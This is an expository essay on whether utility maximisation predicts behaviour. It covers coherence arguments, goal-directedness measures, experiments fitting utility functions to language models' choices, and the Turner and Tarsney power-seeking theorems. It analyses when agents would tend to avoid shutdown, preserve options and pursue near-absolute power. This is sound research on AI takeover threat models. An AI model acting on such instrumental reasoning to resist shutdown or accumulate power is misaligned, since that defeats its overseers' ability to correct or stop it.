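The claim that an agent maximises a utility function can rule out some behaviour if we limit what the function may depend on. Suppose an agent chooses between left and right in three environments, with x, y and z as the possible outcomes.

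| Environment | Left leads to | Right leads to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | y |
| 2 | y | z |
| 3 | z | x |

An agent that always goes left will pick x over y, y over z and z over x if the first option in each pair is on the left. If these preferences are strict, no utility function over outcomes can represent them, because it would need u(x) > u(y) > u(z) > u(x). A utility function over pairs of environment and action can represent the same behaviour by assigning 1 to left and 0 to right in every environment.

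The preferences have to be strict because an agent indifferent between all three outcomes could also go left every time. To rule out indifference, we can charge a penny for going left. Suppose the agent would rather keep the penny but still goes left every time. Then x with the penny is better than x without it, which is at least as good as y with the penny. The same reasoning leads from y to z and from z back to x, so x with the penny would have to be better than itself.

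If an agent chooses between each pair of three outcomes, its three choices can come out in eight ways. Six of them fit a strict ranking, and two are cycles. With ten outcomes there are 45 pairs, and only about one pattern of choices in ten million fits a strict ranking. So the claim that some strict ranking of the ten outcomes explains every choice is strong, even though we can't tell from it which outcome the agent likes best.

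It is strong only if x counts as the same outcome in environments 1 and 3. A polite guest may take an apple from a bowl of two but refuse the last one. The guest looks inconsistent if the outcome is "having an apple", but not if "taking the last apple" is a separate outcome. If the description of an outcome may include the other available options, every pattern of choices again maximises some objective.

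We can see a cycle only by comparing what the agent does in several environments. One critic therefore objected that Shah's construction works less well once we know a system's counterfactual behaviour (what it would do in circumstances that don't arise), which engineers can often find out. Shah agreed that the claim then has content. But the argument Shah was attacking assumed only that a system is intelligent, which doesn't tell us what it would do in each circumstance. We have to study the particular system to learn that. Even then, its counterfactual behaviour rules something out only if the utility function can't depend on the environment itself.

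### Simple objectives

We could also require the objective to be simple. In an environment with 20 states and two actions, a reward that singles out a policy's action in each state takes 20 bits to write down, as many as the policy itself. If we allow only objectives that can be written in at most 10 bits in some fixed language, there are at most 2,047 of them. If each has a single best policy, at most 0.2% of the 1,048,576 deterministic policies are optimal for one of these objectives.

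Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* uses a similar idea to define a system as goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour models it as maximising expected utility. For the twitching robot, a program that prints "twitch" over and over is shorter than one that models the world and looks up a utility function tailored to twitching. The choice of programming language changes the lengths only by a limited amount, although this may matter for small systems.

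Fernandez also gives a looser version, in which a system seems goal-directed to you if you predict it best by treating it as a utility maximiser. Most people, for instance, predict a chess program better by asking which move would help it win than by working through its code. Shah objected that many people predict their laptop best by assuming it wants something, yet they needn't worry that it will take over the world. This counts against the looser version but not against the one about the shortest program. Another commenter pointed out a practical difficulty with both versions. To find out whether the utility model predicts best, we would have to know so much about a system's behaviour that we could probably tell directly whether it would deceive us.

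A simple objective can still specify actions rather than outcomes. "Always go left" is about as simple as an objective can be, and it still produces the cycle. To infer from an agent's objective that the agent will seek resources, we need to know at least that the objective is simple and concerns outcomes.

### Scoring how goal-directed an agent is

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott and colleagues measure how much a given utility function helps predict an agent's behaviour. For each attainable expected utility, they use the most random policy that attains it as a prediction, which assumes nothing about the agent except how well it does. The score is how much more accurately the best of these policies predicts the agent than guessing uniformly at random.

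Suppose an agent opens one of four doors, and the utility is 1 for the door with a prize and 0 for the others.

| Agent | Best prediction | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Always opens the prize door | Prize door 100% | 2 |
| Opens the prize door 70% of the time, each other door 10% | The same percentages | 0.64 |
| Opens a random door | 25% for each door | 0 |
| Always opens the same empty door | Prize door 0%, 33% for each other door | 0.42 |

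An agent that reliably misses the prize gets a positive score, because knowing the utility function helps predict what the agent avoids. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative for agents that do worse than chance.

A utility function that is indifferent between all outcomes no longer explains everything. Every policy attains the same expected utility under it, so the most random policy is the uniform one, and every agent scores 0. But we can still explain any behaviour with a utility function that rewards particular actions. If we give utility 1 to opening the empty door that the last agent always opens, that agent scores the full 2 bits. The score therefore means little until we specify which utility functions are allowed.

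### Competence at many goals

An observer can learn much more about an agent when someone other than the agent chooses its goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that receive a goal and then act on it. A goal may be a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. For each goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest possible. The environment is finite, the agent sees the environment's full state, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent doesn't have to satisfy any axioms of rationality.

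Richens and colleagues prove that one can then work out the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's policy alone. If the true probability of a transition is P, the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof gives the agent goals that amount to a choice between two bets. Suppose a door opens with an unknown probability each time the agent pushes it. If the agent goes left, it wins if the door opens at most k times in ten pushes. If it goes right, it wins if the door opens more than k times. Its first move shows which bet is better. If the door opens 70% of the time, a perfect agent goes right for every k up to 6 and left from 7 on, so an observer who varies k can tell that the probability is about 0.7.

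At P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for n = 11 and 0.07 for n = 101. Even for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as possible, the error is at most 0.22 at n = 101. But this limit can be too loose to be useful for rare transitions. If the transition probability is 0.001, the limit at n = 101 and δ = 0.1 is 0.005, five times the probability itself. The result also requires goals with more than one step. If an agent is optimal only for goals that it must reach with its next action, its policy gives no useful limits on the transition probabilities.

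The twitching robot fails this test as soon as someone asks it to go somewhere. The theorem is informative because the agent must do well on many goals it didn't choose, whereas any policy does well on a goal written to match it. However, the theorem covers only what an agent can do, not what it would pursue without being given a goal or whether it uses anything like a map when it acts. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) extends this line of work to agents that aren't told which task they face. Such an agent sees only its own trajectory, so whatever it knows about the environment must be in its memory.

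### Testing language models for a utility function

Researchers have tested whether a utility function over outcomes fits the choices of language models. When a model answers with a single token, it assigns each possible answer a number, and these numbers determine the answers' probabilities. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) notes that this is exactly a standard economic model of choice, with the numbers as utilities. For a single question, it is also the construction that names actions, with one utility for answering "A" and another for answering "B". The fit is informative only if an outcome keeps roughly the same utility whatever the alternative is and whichever letter labels it.

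Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this with 23 models and 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". The models had to say which of two outcomes they preferred, and the researchers asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers. They then fitted a utility to each outcome with an average μ and a random part of variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

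Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% that coin tosses would produce.

The utilities also predicted other kinds of answers. Larger models valued a lottery at closer to the average utility of its prizes. Asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. This is evidence for a utility function over outcomes, since a utility function defined only over the answers "A" and "B" would predict neither result.

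The size of the utilities is less certain than their order. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. A commenter who reran part of the work suspected that models took the questions to be about which news they would rather hear. When the wording made it explicit that the people in the other option would die, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities became much weaker.

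Pooling the two orders also makes a model that always answers "A" look indifferent between all outcomes, when it behaves like the agent that always goes left. Mazeika and colleagues interpret such answers as indifference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) allowed 24 models to answer "equal preference" or "depends" instead. When asked to state their preferences, the models gave one of these answers at rates from 48.2% to 100%. An answer of "depends" may also reflect a preferential gap, which no single utility function can represent.

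Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, show that averaging a model's choices can hide their inconsistency. They asked five models to say, without reasoning first, which of two violations of seven moral principles was worse. Each model judged 12 sets of pairs, one for each combination of six severity levels and two orders of the options. In 36 of the 60 sets, the majority choices fitted a single ranking of the principles. Coin tosses would do so in about one set in 416, so the choices have structure. But the models followed the ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair in only 8 sets. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. Averaging over all 12 sets gave four of the five models a single ranking, but for three of those four it matched none of the model's individual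 sets.

Averaging can also create cycles, as majority voting did on the board of three, so a model that switches between several consistent rankings can look inconsistent overall. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, suggest that language models mix rankings in this way. They tested seven open-weight models on four tasks. If a model's choices come from one utility function with the same kind of noise for every item, then whenever x usually beats y and y usually beats z, x must beat z at least as often as the higher of those two rates. Nearly every combination of model and task violated this condition by more than chance allows, and a mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking did.

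These violations don't by themselves refute Mazeika and colleagues, whose utility model allows a different amount of noise for each outcome. If x has an average utility of 2 with a standard deviation of 3, while y and z have averages of 1 and 0 with almost no noise, then x is chosen over y 63% of the time and y over z nearly always, but x over z only 75% of the time. Cycles in the majority choices are harder to explain. In a dilemma about a runaway car, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. But Chawla and colleagues also found violations when models compared the populations of cities, which do have a correct ranking, so inconsistent choices don't show that a model lacks values.

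A stricter test is whether a utility function extends to new outcomes. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) took 100 outcomes from the earlier work and ranked seven versions of each from worst to best. When models compared two versions directly, they preferred the better one 97.3% of the time. The models then compared every version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. A better version should win at least as often as a worse one, but all seven were in the right order in only 59.5% of cases, averaged over 16 model configurations. The best configuration, Opus 4.6 with reasoning, reached 80.1%, and letting three GPT-5.4 models reason before answering raised their scores by 17 to 33 percentage points. The test is easy to fail, since one different answer out of 20 can be enough, and the quality of a version still predicted new choices well. A utility function therefore seems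 to be a good approximation with many small reversals.

Results with money are mixed too. If a model judges that someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also judge that they would be indifferent between the first item and the second plus $10. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single utility function can faithfully summarise such answers, though the answers are about a person's preferences, not the model's own. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* finds that models' choices are highly transitive when they decide for themselves, but warns that this doesn't mean they ignore economically irrelevant features.

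### Whether the utilities affect other behaviour

A utility function may fit a model's answers and still be of little help in predicting what the model does elsewhere. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models, and these predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and translate from Chinese. They told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. A model that maximised its fitted utility should do better work for an outcome it ranked highly. Judges compared pairs of texts without seeing the prompts.

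| What the first prompt had | What the second prompt had | First text wins |
|---|---|---|
| A high-ranked outcome | A low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| An appeal to do well | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause | No cause | 40.5% |

The result for high-ranked outcomes is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, since an appeal to do well improved their work. They also took some account of the promised funding, since their work got worse when the cause was harmful. The models may not have believed that their essays would save lives in a particular country, and if so, the experiment is weak evidence of what they would do if they did believe it. But it does show that a utility function can predict nearly all of a model's answers to a questionnaire without predicting how well the model works for the outcomes it ranks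 highest.

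## How the class of objectives changes what can be predicted

Any behaviour is optimal under some objective, but the same first action may be optimal under most objectives in a class. We can then reasonably guess that the agent will take that action, even without knowing its objective. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents to favour the same intermediate steps, such as staying operational, under most final goals. Whether it occurs depends on what the objective assigns values to.

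### Stop or go

Suppose an agent first chooses "stop" or "go" and then presses one of three buttons. Stopping disconnects the buttons, so the outcome is the same whichever one the agent presses. After "go", each button leads to a different outcome, so three of the four possible outcomes require "go".

If each outcome's value is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, ties have probability 0 and each outcome is equally likely to have the highest value. "Go" is therefore the best first action with probability 3/4.

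If we assign the random values to action sequences instead, the probability falls to 1/2, because three of the six sequences begin with "go". There are six because the objective may depend on which button the agent presses, even when the buttons do nothing.

It is also 1/2 if the values are assigned to policies. A deterministic policy specifies the first choice, the button to press after "stop", and the button to press after "go". There are 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 such policies, and 9 of them begin with "go".

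An experiment in computer chess shows the effect for outcomes. Chess programs look some number of moves ahead and score the positions they find there. Beal and Smith replaced the scores with random numbers and let versions of the program play each other. Versions that looked further ahead consistently beat those that looked less far, because they tended to keep more moves available. The best of many random numbers is usually higher than the best of a few, so the search favours positions with many continuations, which in chess are often good positions. A program that looks only one move ahead sees one random number per move, so it has no such tendency.

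### Counting permuted variants

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) makes this kind of argument without choosing a probability distribution. It takes one reward function and forms every variant that can be made by reassigning its values among the states. The same method works for values on outcomes. If the four outcomes have values 4, 3, 2 and 1, there are 24 variants. Each outcome has the highest value in 6 of them, so 18 variants favour "go" and 6 favour "stop".

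The proof swaps values between outcomes. In any variant that favours "stop", the stopped outcome has the highest value. Swapping that value with the value of any of the other three outcomes gives a variant that favours "go". No two swaps produce the same variant, even from different starting variants, because we can tell which swap to undo from the new position of the highest value. At least three variants therefore favour "go" for every one that favours "stop".

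Turner and colleagues say that an inequality holds for "most" objectives if, for every objective, at least as many of its variants strictly satisfy the inequality as its reverse. An even split meets this definition, so they also give conditions under which the reverse claim fails. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) strengthen the result in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. If the options after one action contain n copies of the options after another, at least n/(n + 1) of every objective's variants rank the first action at least as high as the second. In the example, n is 3, which gives 3/4 again.

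One set of options contains a copy of another if relabelling the outcomes turns the second set into part of the first. Having more options isn't enough. Suppose "stop" always leads to outcome A, and "go" offers a choice of two gambles, one with a 70% chance of B and a 30% chance of C, and the other with the chances reversed. If the values are 10, 9 and 0, "stop" is best in four of the six ways to assign them to the outcomes. When A is worth 10 or 9, the better gamble is worth only 6.3 or 7. If the values are 10, 1 and 0, "go" is best in four of the six. The theorem doesn't apply here because no relabelling turns a certain outcome into a gamble. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness in an environment can prevent their results from applying.

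They also warn that counting variants differs from estimating probabilities, since some variants may be more likely to occur in practice. For example, an engineer who wants a machine to stop on request chooses its objective with that in mind, rather than by shuffling values.

### When any function of the policy is allowed

The result for the 18 policies holds in every finite environment. Suppose there are n states with k actions in each, so there are kⁿ deterministic policies. Give each policy an independent random value from the same continuous distribution. Exchanging the values of two policies doesn't change the probability of any set of draws, so all policies are equally likely to be best, each with probability 1/kⁿ. The number of policies that choose a given action in a given state is kⁿ⁻¹. The probability that the best policy chooses that action is therefore

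kⁿ⁻¹ / kⁿ = 1/k.

Every action in every state is equally likely, even if one shuts the agent down and another leaves it with many options, because the derivation doesn't use the transition probabilities.

The best policy's choices in different states are also independent. With 20 states and two actions, someone who has seen the agent's choices in 19 states can still only guess the last one. The same holds for permuted variants. If a function has a single best policy, exactly 1/k of its variants favour each action. The argument covers only deterministic policies, because there are infinitely many randomised ones, and independent random values for all of them would generally have no maximum.

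### Flipping pixels

Turner has also compared several classes of objective in a larger environment. An agent sees a black-and-white image of 100 × 100 pixels and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips pixel 1 at the first step, it "dies", meaning its later actions no longer change the image. If it flips pixel 2 instead, it keeps full control.

Suppose first that the utility depends on the observation history, the full sequence of images the agent sees. Dying leads to only one such history. After flipping pixel 2, the agent has 10,000 options at each of the 49 remaining steps, so it can produce 10,000⁴⁹ = 10¹⁹⁶ histories. Therefore, for any such utility function, at least 10¹⁹⁶/(10¹⁹⁶ + 1) of its variants rank flipping pixel 2 at least as high as dying.

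An action that merely limits the agent gives a similar result. Suppose that after flipping pixel 1, the agent can flip only two of the pixels. It can then produce 2⁴⁹ (about 5.6 × 10¹⁴) histories. Flipping pixel 2 instead leaves 10¹⁹⁶ histories available, about 1.8 × 10¹⁸¹ times as many. Turner rounds 2⁴⁹ down to 10¹⁴ and gets 10¹⁸², but the difference hardly matters at this scale.

An action-observation history also includes the actions, so two histories with the same images count as different if a dead agent tried to flip different pixels. Each first action therefore leads to the same number of histories, 10¹⁹⁶. Swapping the values of the two sets of histories turns every variant that favours one action into a variant that favours the other, so as many variants favour dying as favour flipping pixel 2. Turner concludes that optimal behaviour under these utility functions will tend to look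 like random twitching.

For rewards on states, Turner uses an image of 2 × 2 pixels. The agent maximises its average reward per step and stays in its final state forever, so only the final state matters. A surviving agent has to flip exactly one pixel at each step, so the number of black pixels alternates between odd and even, and only 8 of the 2⁴ = 16 images can appear at the last step. A dead agent has one final image, so 8/9 of the variants favour survival. Turner counts all 16 images and gets 16/17, which would be correct if the agent could also leave the image unchanged.

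| What has a value (2 × 2 image) | Number after dying | Number after flipping pixel 2 | Share of variants favouring survival | Turner's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-observation histories | 3.2 × 10²⁹ | 3.2 × 10²⁹ | 1/2 | Nonexistent |
| Observation histories | 1 | 3.2 × 10²⁹ | All but 1 in 3.2 × 10²⁹ | Strong |
| Final states | 1 | 8 | 8/9 | Moderate |

The shares assume that no two values are equal. Each class in the table contains the one below it, because a reward on states is a special kind of function of the observations, which is a special kind of function of the actions and observations. The tendency is stronger for functions of the observations than for rewards on states, and it disappears for functions of the actions and observations.

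Trajectories, as defined at the beginning, include actions, so arbitrary trajectory-level objectives belong in the first row. But the even split assumes that a dead agent can vary its useless actions from step to step, while a stationary policy has to repeat the same action in the same state. Suppose "stop" leads to a state with three buttons, where the agent stays forever. "Go" leads to a second three-button state, and every button there leads to a third, where the agent stays forever. Deterministic stationary policies produce three different trajectories after "stop" and nine after "go". If we assign random values to these trajectories, or to their occupancy measures, "go" is optimal with probability 3/4, but if we assign them to policies, the probability is still 1/2.

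### Why adding up rewards weakens the tendency

When rewards are assigned to states, many histories must have the same value. In the 2 × 2 image, the 3.2 × 10²⁹ surviving histories end in only eight images, so about 4 × 10²⁸ histories end in each one and have the same average reward. Survival therefore gives the agent eight values that could exceed the value of being dead, instead of 3.2 × 10²⁹.

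The tendency is "moderate" here mainly because the image is small. In the 100 × 100 image, the agent can reach about 1.5 × 10¹³³ final images, although the order of the flips does not affect the result. At that size, even rewards on states favour survival in almost every variant.

Discounting weakens the tendency further, because the agent gives less weight to the later states where its options differ. Suppose "stop" leads to a state S where the agent stays forever. "Go" leads through a corridor C to a choice of three rooms, and the agent stays forever in the one it picks. Each state has an independent random reward, uniform between 0 and 1. After dividing out a common factor, stopping is worth r(S) and going is worth

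(1 − γ) r(C) + γM,

where M is the highest of the three rooms' rewards. The chance that r(S) falls below any given number between 0 and 1 is that number itself, so the chance that "go" is best equals the average value of going. The average of r(C) is 1/2 and the average of M is 3/4, which gives

(1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4 = 1/2 + γ/4.

At γ = 0, only the next state affects the agent's choice, and the chance is 1/2. The chance rises to 0.725 at γ = 0.9 and approaches 3/4 as γ approaches 1.

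Under Turner and colleagues' theorems, we need only compare the places where the agent can end up if the objective is average reward. A result that holds at every discount factor requires the larger branch to contain a copy of everything the agent can do in the smaller one, including on the way in. One of their examples has two rooms with two places each. The agent can remain in either place in the right-hand room, but in only one place in the left-hand room. Anything it can do on the left has a counterpart on the right, so going right is optimal at least as often at any discount factor.

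### What the vNM axioms add

An agent whose preferences satisfy the vNM axioms has a utility function, and its preferences have the same tendencies as that function. If we exchange the names of two of the four outcomes in the stop-or-go example throughout an agent's preferences over lotteries, the new preferences still satisfy the axioms, and their utility function is the old one with those two values exchanged. The variants of the preferences therefore match the variants of the utility function, and 3/4 of them favour "go".

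If the lotteries are over action sequences, the same reasoning gives 1/2. The robot that only twitches satisfies the axioms this way. So the axioms alone never favour one action, and any prediction comes from what counts as an outcome.

Turner takes coherent preferences over outcomes as evidence that an agent will stay alive and keep its options open. The strength of this evidence depends on what other kind of agent it might be. An agent that presses buttons at random chooses "go" half the time, so compared with that agent, having coherent preferences raises the probability of "go" to 3/4. But an agent with no stable preferences, which picks one of the four outcomes at random and brings it about, also chooses "go" with probability 3/4.

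### Agents that settle for good enough

Turner and Tadepalli show that the tendency depends on whether someone can redirect the agent by changing its parameters, such as its utility function, and not on whether the agent finds the best option. They call a decision rule retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever it favours the first set, some rearrangement of its parameters makes it favour the second. If n such rearrangements always exist and never produce the same variant of the parameters twice, at least n times as many variants favour the second set as favour the first.

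A satisficer, for example, picks at random among the options that are good enough. Suppose the four outcomes have values 10, 6, 3 and 0, and the agent accepts anything above 5. In half the variants, the stopped outcome is one of the two acceptable ones, so the agent stops with probability 1/2. In the other half, it always chooses "go". Averaged over all variants, it chooses "go" with probability 3/4, the same as an agent that maximises.

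The figures match because both rules depend only on the values. Shuffling the values makes each outcome equally likely to have any given value, so the agent picks each outcome equally often across all the variants. Turner and Tadepalli prove the general result for any rule that depends only on expected utilities, including rules that minimise utility, take the best of a few randomly drawn options, or choose better options with higher probability.

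For a satisficer, however, the tendency may consist mostly of ties. The paper's example is Pac-Man, with three possible outcomes: being eaten by a ghost, getting a cherry and getting an apple. Six variants assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes in different orders, and the agent accepts anything worth at least 3. Survival is more likely than death in only two of the six variants, not in two thirds of them as the paper states, and the other four are ties. The theorem still holds, because death is never more likely than survival.

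The kinds of targets an agent can be given matter as much as whether it can be retargeted. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player starts with five possible actions, including climbing down a ladder. If the parameters are values for the five actions, at least four fifths of the variants rank some other action at least as high as climbing down. But if the parameters are values for later outcomes, and the player dies unless it climbs down, most variants favour climbing down, because nearly all the outcomes require staying alive. A rule that always picks the same action isn't retargetable. How far training methods can retarget real agents is a separate question.

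### Keeping a log of past actions

The results also depend on how we describe the environment. Suppose that after "stop", a display shows which disconnected button the agent pressed. "Stop" now leads to three distinguishable outcomes instead of one, so if outcomes are given random values, "go" is the better choice with probability 1/2 instead of 3/4.

One critic of Turner objected that we can add a log of past actions to any environment without changing anything else in it. If every state records all the actions that led to it, each action opens up equally many future states, so random rewards on those states no longer favour any action. It seems absurd that a log with no effect on the world could remove an agent's reason to stay operational.

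Turner replied that the log changes the class of objectives. In the new environment, the old objectives are the ones that ignore the log. Most of them still favour "go", but they are now only part of a larger class. If each value in the stop-or-go example can only be 0 or 1, 16 of the 64 functions of the logged outcomes ignore the log.

Turner also pointed out that the log would have to keep recording the agent's choices after the agent was destroyed, which a real security camera couldn't do. The critic answered that the agent might instead be locked in a box where a recorder still registers its choices. Even without a recorder, if the environment is deterministic and nothing erases the past, someone who sees the whole state may be able to work out everything the agent did. Turner accepts that such environments behave much like the case of action-observation histories.

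In reply, Turner explains why the count changes, but also concedes the critic's main point that the environment alone doesn't determine what most objectives favour. To predict that an agent will avoid being shut down, we have to assume that its objective mostly ignores things like the log. This is plausible for goals people would give a machine. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses the same sensitivity to argue against the theorems, noting that if shutdown led to a large enough network of harmless states, most reward functions would favour it.

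Giving simpler objectives more weight doesn't avoid the problem, because an objective about the log can be as simple as "always go left". This weighting also undermines the counting argument. Suppose each extra bit in an objective's description halves its probability. Specifying one of 10¹⁹⁶ swaps takes about 651 bits, so each resulting variant is about 1/10¹⁹⁶ as probable as the original objective, which favours dying. All the variants together are then only about as probable as the original. Simple objectives may still tend to favour survival, but we can't show this by counting variants.

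### What the objective looks at

The commenter tailcalled suggested a way to treat all these cases together. Write the utility of a policy π as

u(π) = r(f(π)),

where f picks out the features of the policy that the objective looks at, and r gives them a value. Suppose most policies lead to nearly the same features, while a few give access to a much wider range. For most choices of r, the best policy will then be one of those few.

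In the stop-or-go example, let f give the outcome. All nine policies that begin with "stop" have the same feature, while the nine that begin with "go" have three different features in total. Random values for r then favour "go" with probability 3/4, though other choices of f give other predictions.

| What f records | Features possible after "stop" | Features possible after "go" | Result with random r |
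|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome | 1 | 3 | "Go" is best with probability 3/4 |
| The action sequence | 3 | 3 | "Go" is best with probability 1/2 |
| The whole policy | 9 | 9 | "Go" is best with probability 1/2 |
| Whether button 1's outcome occurs | "No" | "Yes" or "no" | "Go" is best with probability 1/2, otherwise a tie |
| Which button the agent presses | 3 | The same 3 | Always a tie |

The last two rows differ from the others because the two first actions can produce some of the same features. If everything possible after "stop" is also possible after "go", stopping can never be strictly better than going, for any r.

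When f records what would happen if humans chose differently, the proposal covers the earlier idea of expressing human control as a utility over policies. It therefore applies to objectives that cannot be written as functions of states or observations. An objective may be very general in form and still allow predictions, provided it depends on few enough features.

tailcalled didn't find a general theorem along these lines, and withdrew an attempt to explain why a few policies should control most of the features. The main difficulty is that we have to know f before we can count anything. If f may record the whole policy, every policy-level objective has this form, and the prediction for k actions is again 1/k for each.

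## When greater power predicts a choice

In the stop-or-go example, "go" led to three outcomes and "stop" to one, so "go" clearly gave the agent more power. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asks when we can still predict that an agent will take the more powerful option, if we know only that it maximises expected utility over outcomes. That is a substantial assumption, and Tarsney doubts the argument that capable agents would come to satisfy it because they could otherwise be exploited.

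### A random agent in a decision tree

The agent moves through a finite decision tree that ends in one of at least three possible outcomes. At some points the agent picks the branch, and at others the branch is random. Only the final outcome has a value. Each plan the agent can follow from a given position produces a lottery over outcomes. The agent's power at that position depends on the set of lotteries it can choose from, and the position is worth as much to the agent as the best lottery in the set.

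Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random. The distribution must be:

- symmetric, so that all permuted variants of a utility function are equally likely;
- regular, so that every region of utility functions with positive volume has some chance of coming up;
- almost surely non-uniform, so that the agent has probability 0 of being indifferent between all outcomes.

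The values of different outcomes may be correlated, and two of them may be equal. The agent picks at random between options that tie.

A ranking of positions is weakly convergent if a random agent, offered two positions, is at least as likely to take the higher-ranked one as the lower-ranked one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to take the higher-ranked one, and absolutely convergent if the agent takes it with probability 1. In each case, this must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

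### What counts as more power

By one natural definition, inclusion, a position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. Tarsney's Proposition 1 is that more power in this sense is strictly but not absolutely convergent. Suppose "stop" leads to A for certain, and "go" lets the agent choose between A and B. An agent that prefers B goes, while one that prefers A can get A either way, so it goes half the time. If A and B never have the same value, the agent goes with probability 3/4. If they can tie, the probability is lower but still above 1/2, because regularity gives B some chance of being better.

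The choice is certain only if the stronger position allows an improvement in every direction. Formally, all the weaker position's lotteries must lie in the interior of the stronger position's set of lotteries, away from its edges. Suppose the weaker position gives A, B and C equal chances, while the stronger one lets the agent raise the chance of any one of them to 1/2, lowering the other two to 1/4. Raising the chance of its favourite outcome is an improvement for every agent that isn't indifferent between all three. For an agent with values 1, 0.5 and 0, expected utility rises from 0.5 to 0.625. Proposition 2 is that power in this sense is absolutely convergent.

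Such an agent will also give something up or take some risk to reach the stronger position. An attempt that might instead lead to the outcome worth 0 is worthwhile as long as the chance of that outcome is below 20%.

Tarsney suggests that these results cover some familiar cases, such as avoiding destruction and gathering information. An agent that no longer exists has only one lottery left, whatever happens without it. If a surviving agent could get that same lottery by doing nothing, it has every option that destruction would leave it, and usually more. Free information never shrinks the set of available lotteries, because the agent could ignore what it learns. Both cases are idealised, since gathering information usually takes time or resources, and an agent's presence alone may provoke others.

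Inclusion doesn't apply to the original stop-or-go example, where stopping leads to an outcome that going can't produce. Permuted inclusion covers this case by letting us relabel the outcomes first, as Turner and colleagues do. By Proposition 3, having at least as much power in this sense is weakly convergent, but having more isn't strictly convergent. In Tarsney's counterexample, the agent chooses between "up", which leads to a single lottery, and "down", which offers two.

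| | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, mild option | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, strong option | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Swapping the names A and B turns the lottery for "up" into the mild option, so "down" offers the equivalent of "up" plus one more lottery. But C has the same chance in every lottery, so agents go up if they prefer A to B and down if they prefer B to A, and both preferences are equally likely. The strong option helps only agents that would already have gone down. In the stop-or-go example, by contrast, each extra button can attract agents that would otherwise have stopped.

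Strict convergence returns if the relabelled lotteries have to lie in the interior of the stronger position's set.

### Choices that power does not rank

All these definitions leave many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney proves that this is unavoidable, because no ranking that covers every pair is even weakly convergent. The proof compares two kinds of power over three outcomes. "Block" lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other two equally likely. "Boost" lets the agent raise the chance of one outcome to 3/5 and leaves the others at 1/5 each.

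| Values of the three outcomes | Expected utility of "block" | Expected utility of "boost" |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 4/5 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

An agent that is easy to please mainly wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. A distribution can meet all three conditions and still put nearly all its probability on either kind of agent, so we can't tell from the conditions which option a random agent is more likely to take.

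We can make a prediction if we know more about the distribution. If the three values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the agent blocks with probability 2/3, because blocking is better whenever the middle value is more than a third of the way from the worst to the best. This probability depends as much on the assumed distribution as on the options.

### When nearly any outcome is within reach

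These gaps matter less for an agent that could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any expected utility maximiser, because it can then choose its favourite outcome. Nearly absolute power is nearly as good. The agent with values 1, 0.5 and 0 would accept up to a 20% risk of the worst outcome to raise its favourite outcome's chance from 1/3 to 1/2. It would accept a risk of almost 50% to be able to get any outcome with 99% probability.

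Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts more about future AI agents if they have a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. It predicts less in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people have rivals and pursuing power rules out other things, such as a quiet private life.

Even absolute power does not have to reduce anyone else's power. Tarsney imagines a group ordering a pizza, where everyone would accept any topping someone else suggested, so each person has absolute power over the pizza. They would have to compete for power only if they wanted different toppings and refused to defer to each other.

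### When acts have value of their own

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, also gives an agent random desires, but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. Gallow counts the agent's act as part of the outcome, so reaching A by stopping and reaching A by going are different outcomes with independent values. The reason is that an agent may care how it spends its time. An agent that wants to calculate digits of pi, for example, might not want to interrupt its work to seize resources.

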